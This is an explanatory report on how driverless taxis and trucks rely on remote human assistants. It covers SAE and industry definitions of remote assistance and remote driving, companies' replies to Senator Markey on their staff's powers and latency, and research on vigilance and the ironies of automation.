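# When automated vehicles call on humans: event-driven assistance, continuous monitoring and human oversight

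## How driving is divided between the vehicle and people

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks keep staff on duty to answer requests for help from the vehicles. In an ordinary case, a taxi comes to a street where a road crew has set out cones in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot determine with confidence which lane they close. The car stops and sends a request to an employee in an operations centre, who looks at live video from its cameras, rewinds it if necessary, and marks the closed lane. The car checks that the other lane is clear and drives on. The exchange takes seconds, and a passenger may notice only a pause.

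The question about the cones comes from *Fleet response*, in which Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, explained what its remote staff do. Driverless trucks send such questions too. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an "unusual road closure" as an example of when one of Aurora's trucks would benefit from human judgment. Interiano was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who in February 2026 questioned Aurora and six other American operators about their remote staff. The seven replies give some detail, but each is a company's account of itself.

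### The driving task and its limits

Engineers call the real-time work of driving the *dynamic driving task*. It includes steering, braking and accelerating, as well as watching the road, recognising what is on it and responding. The definition comes from J3016, a taxonomy published by the standards body SAE International. Waymo cites the 2021 edition in its reply to Markey. Choosing a destination and scheduling a trip are not part of the task, so an employee who sends a robotaxi to a new destination, a possibility mentioned in Tesla's reply to Markey, is not driving the car under this definition.

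An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. In the example, the ADS steered, braked and watched for cyclists throughout, and the employee supplied one fact about the cones. The industry calls this help remote assistance, and it is event-driven because a request from the vehicle triggers it.

The limits, called the *operational design domain*, are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which engineers designed the ADS. A service's limits can change considerably within a year, as Waymo's freeway rides show. The company began the rides in late 2025, stopped them in May 2026 because of trouble at construction sites, changed the software and resumed them in July. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According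 to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and wants proof that they can cope with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states but continued to operate on surface streets.

The DMV's order changed the permit, not the operational design domain, which the developer sets. A driverless car can serve only roads that both the permit and the design domain cover.

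A trip can also leave the domain while the vehicle is still inside the mapped area, for example when snow starts to fall or water covers the road. When this happens, or when part of the system fails, a person or the ADS must respond, and J3016 calls that response the *fallback*. Either the person takes over, or the ADS brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave Markey the example of an automated pullover, which its vehicles can perform without a connection to staff.

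A vehicle that stops to ask about traffic cones has not yet begun fallback. According to Motional's reply to Markey, the car first comes to a controlled stop and sends a request with its own proposed plan. A person approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blockage, and the car proceeds if the ADS finds the way safe. If nobody can resolve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send staff to it. Aurora has a safety requirement that a missing response, whatever its cause, should not affect the truck's safety. In that case, the ADS would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

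A car in a minimal risk condition is stable and stopped, but some risk remains. If it has stopped in a live freeway lane, for example, a truck can run into it. Waymo has built a tool for roughly this situation. A specially trained employee can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with its steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the travel lane and on the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

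### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere and in all conditions). The division between person and machine is at issue in Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must notice trouble and who must deal with it.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who must notice trouble | Who must deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road | The driver | The driver |
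| 3 | The ADS, within its operational design domain | The ADS, which then issues a takeover request | The person in the driver's seat, within a limited time |
| 4 | The ADS, within its operational design domain | The ADS | The ADS, which reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |

A Level 2 driver must watch constantly to catch mistakes that the car gives no warning of. At Level 3 the person may look away from the road but must stay fit to drive and ready to respond. Under J3016, the person is also expected to notice and react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even if the ADS has not raised an alarm. At Level 4 nobody aboard needs to be awake, sober or licensed. The vehicle may send questions to a person elsewhere, but its safety must not depend on an answer.

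Most of the automation that companies sell still needs a driver. The Chinese company WeRide's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), report more than 100,000 deliveries of an automation package for private cars, compared with a worldwide Level 4 fleet of about 4,100 vehicles. WeRide markets the package as "L2++/L3". SAE has no Level 2++, and the driver of a Level 2 car still has to watch the road.

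The levels record what a system's designers intend, not how well it performs. In the incidents behind the California order, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Similar incursions in May had led to a recall. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which attributes them partly to "failing to recognize the construction zone". An ADS that does not recognise a construction zone has no basis for stopping before it or requesting human help. A Level 2 driver would have had a duty to catch the error, but no human has that duty at Level 4.

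### The people in and around the vehicle

A private car at Level 2 or 3 relies on its driver. A company testing a Level 4 system often puts a *safety driver* in the driver's seat, an employee who watches the road constantly and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Waymo may go back to using safety drivers on freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), which mentions possible tests outside California.

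A robotaxi passenger has no driving duties and often no means of driving. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, for example, has no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers can still call for help, and Tesla's staff can talk with them over a two-way audio link. But there may be no passenger aboard to report a problem. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, based on the state regulator's data, that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are empty.

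The employee who answered the question about the cones is a *remote assistant*. Each company has its own title for the job, such as Zoox's "TeleGuidance tactician", and assistants can work far from the road. Aurora's are in Texas and Pennsylvania, and Waymo's are in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A *remote driver*, by contrast, steers or brakes the vehicle from a distance. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla permits it as a last resort. An employee can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at no more than 10 mph, so that it doesn't have to wait in an awkward spot for someone to fetch it.

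When neither the software nor the remote assistant can get a stopped car moving, Waymo's Roadside Assistance staff go out to it and retrieve it by hand.

Police officers sometimes have to intervene too. Waymo has a team of senior assistants in the United States who deal with officers, riders and tow trucks after a collision. In November 2026, however, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a driverless Waymo tried to get past the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers, and the Highway Patrol had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker. The officers noticed the problem and dealt with it, although no SAE level assigns either task to police.

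### How large the service has become

Waymo is the leading operator in the United States. In February 2026, its *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relays a report by the news site Semafor based on unnamed sources, said that Waymo had roughly 4,000 vehicles by October and aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027. The October figure is believable, since the recall a few months earlier covered some 3,800 vehicles. The 2027 target is harder to judge, and Semafor's sources spoke before California closed its freeways to the company.

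In November Waymo claimed "over half a million trips each week". That is plausible, since Hubbard's figures from the California Public Utilities Commission show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, in California alone. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* puts the number at 13, of which five had freeway service before the pause.

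Tesla has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025. By November 2026, it was offering the public Cybercab rides there and in Dallas, according to Asianet Newsable. Zoox is the other rival mentioned most often. Motional, May Mobility and Nuro also run or test automated passenger vehicles, and Aurora runs driverless trucks.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest service in China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. It had reached 30 cities worldwide by October, and its vehicles covered about 34 million "autonomous kilometers" in the third quarter, according to Baidu (2026). Waymo adds about 50 million miles (80 million kilometres) a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The two totals may not be comparable, because Waymo counts only miles with nobody at the wheel,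 while "autonomous" driving can include driving with a safety driver. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East.

Europe is at an earlier stage, and Chinese companies are doing much of the testing and deployment there. Pony.ai started a service in Zagreb in April 2026 and began fully driverless test rides with invited passengers in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). WeRide runs a shuttle at Zurich airport with no safety staff on board. Baidu is testing in London with Uber and Lyft, and Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027.

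In fleets of this size, a rare event happens somewhere every day, and the arrangement in the example has to work for other road users who never agreed to it. A vehicle that requests help at every doubt will hold up traffic and overload its staff, but if it asks too seldom it will drive between the cones. None of the seven companies told Markey how often their vehicles request help. It also matters what the assistant's answer is allowed to change, because identifying a closed lane, proposing a path across a private driveway and moving the car directly are very different powers. Even with better software, a remote assistant would hear of a problem only if the vehicle detected it first, so it is not obvious that the assistant is overseeing the vehicle.

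## Advice or control, on request or all the time

On 4 February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that some of the people who guide the company's cars work in the Philippines. Senator Markey called this "completely unacceptable". In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) recalls that three people who believed Waymo had admitted something shameful then contacted him. As he understood it, they thought foreign workers were controlling American cars.

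Miller thought the job was closer to air traffic control than to remote driving, because the staff guide the cars but do not steer them. Senator Markey compared the staff to aircraft dispatchers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected that comparison in his reply, saying that a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole journey, while a Waymo assistant does not continuously monitor any car.

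Miller's comparison with air traffic controllers is accurate about steering but not about monitoring, because controllers follow their aircraft throughout. A company can choose what a remote person may do to a vehicle independently of who starts the contact.

### Two definitions that overlap

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes and compares the definitions of remote assistance and remote driving in SAE's taxonomy, J3016. Clause 3.23 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a remotely located human to a driverless vehicle. It is meant to help the trip continue when the ADS meets "a situation it cannot manage". Clause 3.24 defines remote driving as the real-time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, by a remote driver. The clause lists braking,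 steering, accelerating and shifting gear as examples.

Clause 3.23 specifies both what the person contributes and how the contact begins, while clause 3.24 specifies only what the person does. Under clause 3.24, a person is therefore a remote driver whether they drive a car across a city from a desk or take over for twenty metres at the car's request. A person who watches a driverless shuttle all day and sends it advice unasked does not obviously fit either clause.

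The definitions also overlap, because recognising what is on the road is as much a part of the dynamic driving task as steering. On a literal reading, an assistant who identifies which lane a row of cones closes, while the car waits in traffic, is performing part of that task in real time and is therefore a remote driver. SAE is unlikely to have meant this, because clause 3.23 would then cover almost nothing. But Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the line between assistance and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he maintains that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the industry is putting off the question of accountability for them.

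In November 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group that works under SAE, tried to clear up the confusion with a best practice that describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote location, "without direct control of the vehicle" (AVSC, 2023). DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a French transport ministry paper, reproduces the consortium's definitions, which sort functions by how quickly someone must perform them. A remote assistant helps with tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, accepting a gap or overtaking, which take seconds. A remote driver performs operational functions, such as steering to stay in lane or braking for a sudden hazard, which take milliseconds.

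An assistant may confirm or change a planned manoeuvre, identify an unknown object, temporarily suspend a particular driving rule or close off an area. Choosing the destination counts as dispatch rather than assistance. The AVSC calls an event or condition that prompts a vehicle to seek help a *trigger*, and developers define their triggers in advance. Its best practice defines monitoring separately from assistance, as continual oversight of a vehicle from beyond line of sight. A proposal for United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, similarly describes remote intervention as support for tactical functions while the ADS performs the entire driving task.

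Aurora told Markey that it "led the charge" for these definitions within the AVSC, so companies helped set the definitions they now use to classify their own staff. Koopman nevertheless welcomed the document, calling it useful and timely in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He took it to mean that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. In 2026 he complained that the companies talk about the assistants' role when they should be showing that the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together.

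With the two distinctions separated, there are four possible arrangements.

| | The person acts on an event, usually a request | The person watches throughout and decides when to act |
|---|---|---|
| The person advises and the ADS drives | A Waymo assistant marks the lane that a road crew's cones close | An operator watching a driverless shuttle notices a defect and instructs the ADS to stop |
| The person drives | A Tesla employee moves a stranded robotaxi at up to 10 mph | A driver at a desk uses a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car for a whole trip |

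Companies have been slow to talk about unrequested advice. Shi and colleagues call it proactive remote assistance, and they count the operator's own discovery of a problem as an event. DGITM also allows for it, and lets the system, an operator who thinks the system needs help, or a passenger start an intervention.

Someone outside the car can also request help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a video in which bystanders plead with an unresponsive Waymo to move. A police officer scans a QR code on its side to reach Waymo's specialists, and about half a minute later he can climb into the front seat. With their help, he then takes nearly a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. The help was event-driven, but it was the officer who noticed the problem and called.

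The British standards body BSI used to define remote driving much as SAE does. The April 2023 edition of its vocabulary (BSI, 2023) instead follows the Law Commission, so remote driving now includes monitoring a vehicle from beyond line of sight with a view to immediate safety-critical intervention. BSI excludes such interventions from remote assistance. An employee whose job is to notice danger and step in is therefore a remote driver, even if they never touch a control. The definition gives more weight to what the employer expects than to the equipment provided. This seems right, because a company that relies on someone to prevent crashes has given that person part of the driver's job.

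### One request to Waymo, step by step

When a delivery truck half blocks a narrow street and the ADS of an approaching Waymo taxi cannot choose a way past, it can request help from remote assistance. According to McNamara, the ADS also does so when more context may be useful, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". J3016 defines remote assistance only for situations that the ADS cannot manage, so some of Waymo's requests fall outside the definition because they are more cautious than it requires.

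Waymo's software matches each request with an available assistant certified for that kind of request. Some requests only require looking inside the car to see whether it is occupied or needs cleaning, while others involve a path around an obstacle. Assistants take a test for each kind and recertify every six months, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use. AVSC (2026) has since issued guidance on how companies should train and assess people for this work.

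The ADS keeps reassessing the street in the meantime, since the truck may drive off or a gap may open. According to Waymo, the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself before an assistant answers.

If the request is still open, the assistant looks at live video and a three-dimensional rendering of what the ADS has detected around the car. Waymo explains that the answer can be more or less directive. Marking a lane as closed influences the car's path only indirectly. The assistant can also request a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for the car to evaluate. On average, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions.

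The ADS then checks the answer against its own sensor data. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car reverses to make room, the assistant again suggests merging, and the car merges. The ADS can also reject a suggestion, and Waymo tests every software release to check that it rejects unsafe paths.

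Once the car proceeds, the assistant returns to the pool, and the next request comes from another vehicle. Nobody has to watch how the manoeuvre turns out. Waymo logs all exchanges and audits them regularly, but it conceded in a filing with California's utilities regulator that, unless an expert reviews a stoppage by hand, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed help to proceed.

### What each company lets its staff do

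The seven companies describe different powers in their letters to Markey. The table runs roughly from the least direct to the most direct.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Answer a truck's request with information or advice | No remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" in ambiguous situations | The ADS overrides input that could create a risk |
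| May Mobility | Approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes, or suggest one | The ADS must validate the choice and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or propose a path | The ADS decides whether and how to follow the guidance |
| Motional | Approve a plan, propose another path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop | The ADS cannot hand over the driving |
| Waymo | Answer a question, request a lane or propose a path; nudge a stopped car out of a fast lane | Nudging only at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, by specially trained staff |
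| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, and steer it as a last resort | Steering begins at 2 mph or less and never exceeds 10 mph |

Companies can use different terms for similar jobs. In its letter to Markey, Motional said it does not use remote assistance operators, then described "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who do much the same work. The letter also includes rare detail about the content of the requests. In 2022 about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. That share has since dropped to about 6 per cent, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. Because these figures are shares, they do not show whether the total number of requests fell.

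May Mobility says its staff approve or suggest choices that may take the vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". People who can lift a built-in restriction have considerable influence over the vehicle, even if they cannot steer it.

Tesla's staff have the widest powers and can also reboot a car's systems or unlock its doors, but they wait to be called. They watch a queue of help requests from cars and riders and can connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns it to them. A month before Tesla replied, Miller described its Austin staff as monitoring the fleet remotely and intervening when cars got stuck. Tesla's own account is more specific, but no independent body has confirmed it.

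Baidu and WeRide did not receive Markey's questions. Miller reports that both employ remote operators who can drive the vehicles, though he finds the details "opaque". McNamara also alluded to American and Chinese companies that use remote driving, but he has a commercial reason to draw the contrast, so his remark is weak support for Miller's report. If Miller is right, event-driven remote driving is much more common worldwide than the American letters suggest.

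*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the investigation, found that all seven replies included an assurance that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance matters because a person is plainly an adviser if the ADS can check and refuse every suggestion they make. Some of the powers in the table are harder to classify as advice or control.

### Cases near the line

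Shi and colleagues propose a test for where advice ends and control begins, which job titles and equipment do not show. The test depends on where the vehicle's software uses the human input. They divide the software's work into three stages: Sense, where it interprets sensor data; Plan, where it chooses a manoeuvre and a path; and Act, where it controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Input that enters at Sense or Plan is remote assistance, because the ADS still has to turn it into movement and can verify, change or override it before doing so. Input that goes directly to Act is remote driving.

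By this test, someone could give remote assistance even by using a steering wheel. If the software cannot classify a dark patch on the road as an obstacle or a shadow, the assistant might steer straight over it on the screen. The vehicle could treat that input as information that the patch is harmless and still do all the driving itself.

A one-word answer can also be hard to classify. Darcyne Foldenauer, the AVSC's director, gave AutoVision News the example of temporary lane markings that lead onto the shoulder, where the car does not normally drive. An assistant looks at the images and confirms that the car may follow the markings. The ADS does all the steering, so the "yes" is assistance under Shi and colleagues' test. But without it, the car would not enter the shoulder. Other researchers, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, put some inputs of this kind in a separate category called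 *remote intervention*, which covers releasing a vehicle to start or continue, initiating a safe stop and switching off the ADS. All of these change what the vehicle does without anyone steering it.

The ADS's ability to refuse advice gives less protection in Foldenauer's example than the companies' assurance implies. If there is a cyclist on the shoulder, the ADS can detect the cyclist and wait. But it sent the request because it could not establish whether the car should use the shoulder, and it may have no independent way to check the answer. The car can therefore act on a wrong "yes", as a Waymo did when it passed a stopped school bus because an assistant had given it incorrect information. Markey's office cites that case against the industry. The assistant is still not a remote driver, but "advice" understates the influence of an answer that the car needs before it will move and may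 be unable to check.

Waymo's 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane is harder to classify as advice or control. McNamara calls it an additional safeguard and denies, in the same answer, that anyone at Waymo can start driving a car remotely. However, the tool's speed and fixed steering angle are the kind of values that belong to the Act stage. The employee is driving if they set these values and the car only carries them out, but assisting if the ADS treats the prompt as a proposed path, checks for traffic and can refuse. McNamara does not explain which happens.

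The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and examined, among other things, whether the work was remote assistance or remote driving. It confirmed that Waymo follows the AVSC's best practice. The audit is useful independent evidence about the everyday requests, but McNamara does not mention the 2 mph tool when describing it. There was also no experience of the tool's use on public roads when Waymo disclosed it.

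Tesla's direct control is remote driving under every definition here. The ADS must first grant the employee access. Tesla says in one answer that the car must be moving at 2 mph or less when direct control starts, and in another that it must be stationary. The system also checks connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands, and it limits speed and acceleration.

These restrictions reduce the danger but don't change the classification, because SAE's clause sets no minimum speed or duration. BSI's standard for slow vehicles on fixed routes, *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, lists remote driving "under very limited conditions" as a separate function from remote assistance. Under FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy, a remote driver also has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and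 speed. Tesla's nudge is harder to classify. The company lists it with door locks and reboots as a "discrete" command, but it moves the car, and it raises the same question about the Act stage as Waymo's tool.

Zoox's account leaves unclear whether its staff watch the cars all the time or only respond to requests. The company told Markey that staff monitor the robotaxis in the fleet and that they are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. These statements are compatible if monitoring means tracking where the cars are and how busy the staff are, but harder to reconcile if it means watching the road for mistakes. Waymo explicitly denies that its assistants watch cars to identify when to intervene, and Zoox gives no such denial. Zoox does state that staff need not respond in real time to avoid a collision, which would put them outside BSI's definition of a remote driver.

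Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because a person can monitor effectively only with a defined objective. A company that claims to monitor its fleet should therefore specify what its staff must detect and how they must respond. Watching the cars adds little to a system in which vehicles request help unless staff have such a duty, and giving them one makes the company depend on sustained human attention, which is notoriously hard to maintain.

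### How much the delay matters

Markey objected to assistants in the Philippines partly because of *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote human, not counting the time the person needs to think. His office asked all seven companies for figures and followed up by correspondence.

The table below adds the distance a car at 35 mph would cover while a picture travels to the operations centre and a command comes back. The distances are our calculations, not the companies' figures, and assume the same delay in both directions for every company except Motional.

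| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 35 mph, there and back |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 3.1–4.4 m; worst case 15.6 m |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | 4.7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | 5.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6.3 m |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | 7.8 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms (worst case) | 10.4 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given | |

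The picture from a Waymo car takes 250 ms to reach the company's assistants in the Philippines, and a command would take another 250 ms to return. In that half second, a car travels about 7.8 metres at 35 mph (about 15.6 metres per second) and about 0.45 metres at 2 mph (0.89 metres per second). Waymo reserves its 2 mph tool for staff in the United States, where the shorter delay reduces the distance to about 0.27 metres.

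These figures exclude the time a person needs to decide how to react to danger, which DGITM puts at about one second on average. With that second added, the car at 35 mph travels more than 23 metres before a command reaches it, and most of that distance is due to the person, not the network. Low speed is therefore a more effective safeguard for remote driving than a faster connection, and both Tesla and Waymo have chosen it.

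Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether geography matters. McNamara argued that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, and pointed out that Waymo's American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures undermine this argument, since latency from the Philippines is two-thirds higher. The office has the stronger argument for the Pacific crossing. Light takes at least 50 ms to travel the 11,000 km or so from California to Manila in optical fibre, so distance alone accounts for about half of the extra 100 ms. But that extra delay is dangerous only if the person is doing a task in which a tenth of a second matters.

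Latency does matter for remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla gave no latency figure, although its figure would be the most useful because its staff may drive remotely. Tesla's connection checks offer some reassurance, but the company did not disclose the connection quality it requires. If its latency were also 250 ms each way, a car at 10 mph would travel about 2.2 metres before a command arrived, or about 6.7 metres if the operator took a second to react.

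Advice is less sensitive to delay because the ADS continues to steer and brake while it waits. None of the companies claims to use its assistants in the way Markey's office pictures, where a vehicle is suddenly in danger and needs guidance within milliseconds. According to McNamara, Waymo's requests are not meant to help avoid collisions. An assistant who takes five seconds to work out which lane is closed will answer after 5.3 seconds from an American centre and 5.5 seconds from the Philippines. In either case, a cyclist at 15 km/h will have moved more than 20 metres since the assistant first saw the scene. The answer is out of date mainly because the assistant needs time to think, and the car is safe only if the ADS checks the street again before it moves.

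Zoox relies on such a check. It assured Markey that a robotaxi would not act on guidance from a stale picture if the guidance "conflicts with reality". This is credible when the ADS can perceive the conflict, as with the cyclist, but less credible when the assistant has supplied something the ADS could not work out for itself. If a police officer waves traffic into a lane and then closes it while the assistant is typing, the answer will be wrong when it arrives, and the ADS may be no better at reading the officer's second gesture than the first. Delay also matters when nothing dangerous is happening, because a car waiting for an answer may be blocking a street.

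A more serious problem arises when advice takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the ADS is designed to work. Shi and colleagues give the example of an assistant who tells the vehicle that an area is drivable when the ADS has detected an object there. The vehicle may then ignore the object, and it can no longer reliably avoid a collision. In their view, the assistant must monitor the vehicle continuously for as long as it remains outside the domain, whereas monitoring inside the domain is optional. An assistant who began by answering a request then has to keep watching, and needs up-to-date information to do so.

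The connection may also fail altogether. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its design domain and continues with a remote operator's guidance. Halfway through, the signal degrades and the operator can no longer guide the vehicle properly. The ADS cannot be relied on to perform a suitable minimal risk manoeuvre in conditions it was not designed for. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

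A Level 4 vehicle has to be able to stop safely without help, and needing help to set off again is an inconvenience. The industry's practice of pulling over when the connection is poor therefore does not by itself show that the cars depend on their assistants, although Markey's office sees it as an admission that they do. The office's criticism would apply to Brettin and colleagues' construction site, however, because the vehicle there has driven to a place where it may not be able to stop safely by itself.

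Braking in a straight line is not a general solution. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked while another vehicle was following it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that the strategy could be unsafe under their assumptions. J3016 does not directly address remote help outside the design domain. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing such help only if the vehicle has a system that could still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection failed at that moment.

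## Watching all the time and being called back to the wheel

An assistant who guides a vehicle outside its design domain has to watch it continuously for a few minutes, as safety drivers and Level 2 drivers do for hours. All three have to notice errors that the vehicle does not report, and on most days there is no serious error to find. Psychologists knew that people are bad at this long before cars that could steer themselves went on sale.

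### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to do well, but the longer they watched their screens, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

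Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a plain white dial in equal steps, one a second, and reported each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times every 20 minutes. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes sessions of one hour, two hours, and two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Participants missed more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not improve for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered completely.

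Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Shalev describes the fall as drastic, but the National Academies put it at about 10 per cent after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where participants at first detected between 67 and 85 per cent of signals. By the end, one group still detected about 75 per cent and the other two slightly more than half. People therefore continue to notice things after half an hour, but a safety driver who misses a quarter of errors is a poor safeguard when one missed error can kill someone.

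The clock was also easier than driving in one respect, because it gave participants 36 signals an hour. People miss a larger share of signals as signals become rarer, and a safety driver may go weeks without seeing an error that would cause a crash. But a road is more interesting to watch than a white dial, and a person in the car has their own safety to think of.

Mackworth tried several ways of keeping people alert. In one version of the test, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made their performance worse overall, but they detected many more skips once it arrived. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a "danger zone", where participants had been told to expect more signals. This had no effect. According to *The vigilance decrement*, interruptions and feedback on performance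 helped, while urging people to be especially attentive did not. Since the telephone message also urged people to try harder, its benefit probably came from the interruption. A company that employs safety drivers should therefore expect more from breaks and feedback than from reminders that the job is important.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, in which an observer receives a noisy impression of each event and reports a signal if the impression is strong enough. The observer's sensitivity, *d′*, is the difference between the average impression with a signal and the average without one, divided by the standard deviation:

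*d′* = (μ<sub>signal</sub> − μ<sub>noise</sub>) / σ

An observer misses more signals if their sensitivity (*d′*) falls, if they start to demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, or if they stop looking. In 1963, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell, while Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting signals.

The difference between these explanations matters for cars because a camera can detect that a driver has looked away, but cannot easily detect that a driver has seen a cyclist ahead and is waiting another second to find out whether the car will brake, as it has every time before.

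The psychologist Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement arises because laboratory researchers make people keep an artificial watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review that discusses his objection, replies that studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers detect fewer critical events as time passes, even in realistic conditions. These studies are good evidence that the effect is not confined to laboratories, although the size of the decline on a laboratory dial can't be used to estimate its size on a road.

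### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why better automation can make the human's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails.

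Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely abnormalities for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to watch for them. But then someone must notice if the alarm fails, and an operator will not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

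Bainbridge's half-hour limit is stronger than the clock results justify, but her next argument does not depend on it. She argues that when a company installs a computer because it makes some decisions better and faster than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Her argument applies better to a chemical process than to a car, because a driver can easily see that an ADS is about to hit something, even without being able to check how it weighs its sensor data.

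Taking over is also difficult because manual skills deteriorate without use, and an operator usually needs them when something unusual has happened and ordinary skill isn't enough. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly without that preparation acts on minimal information.

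She advised shutting the process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. With slower failures, well-practised responses can give the operator some time. A Level 4 vehicle that reaches a minimal risk condition by itself fits this advice, but Uber's 2018 test cars did not.

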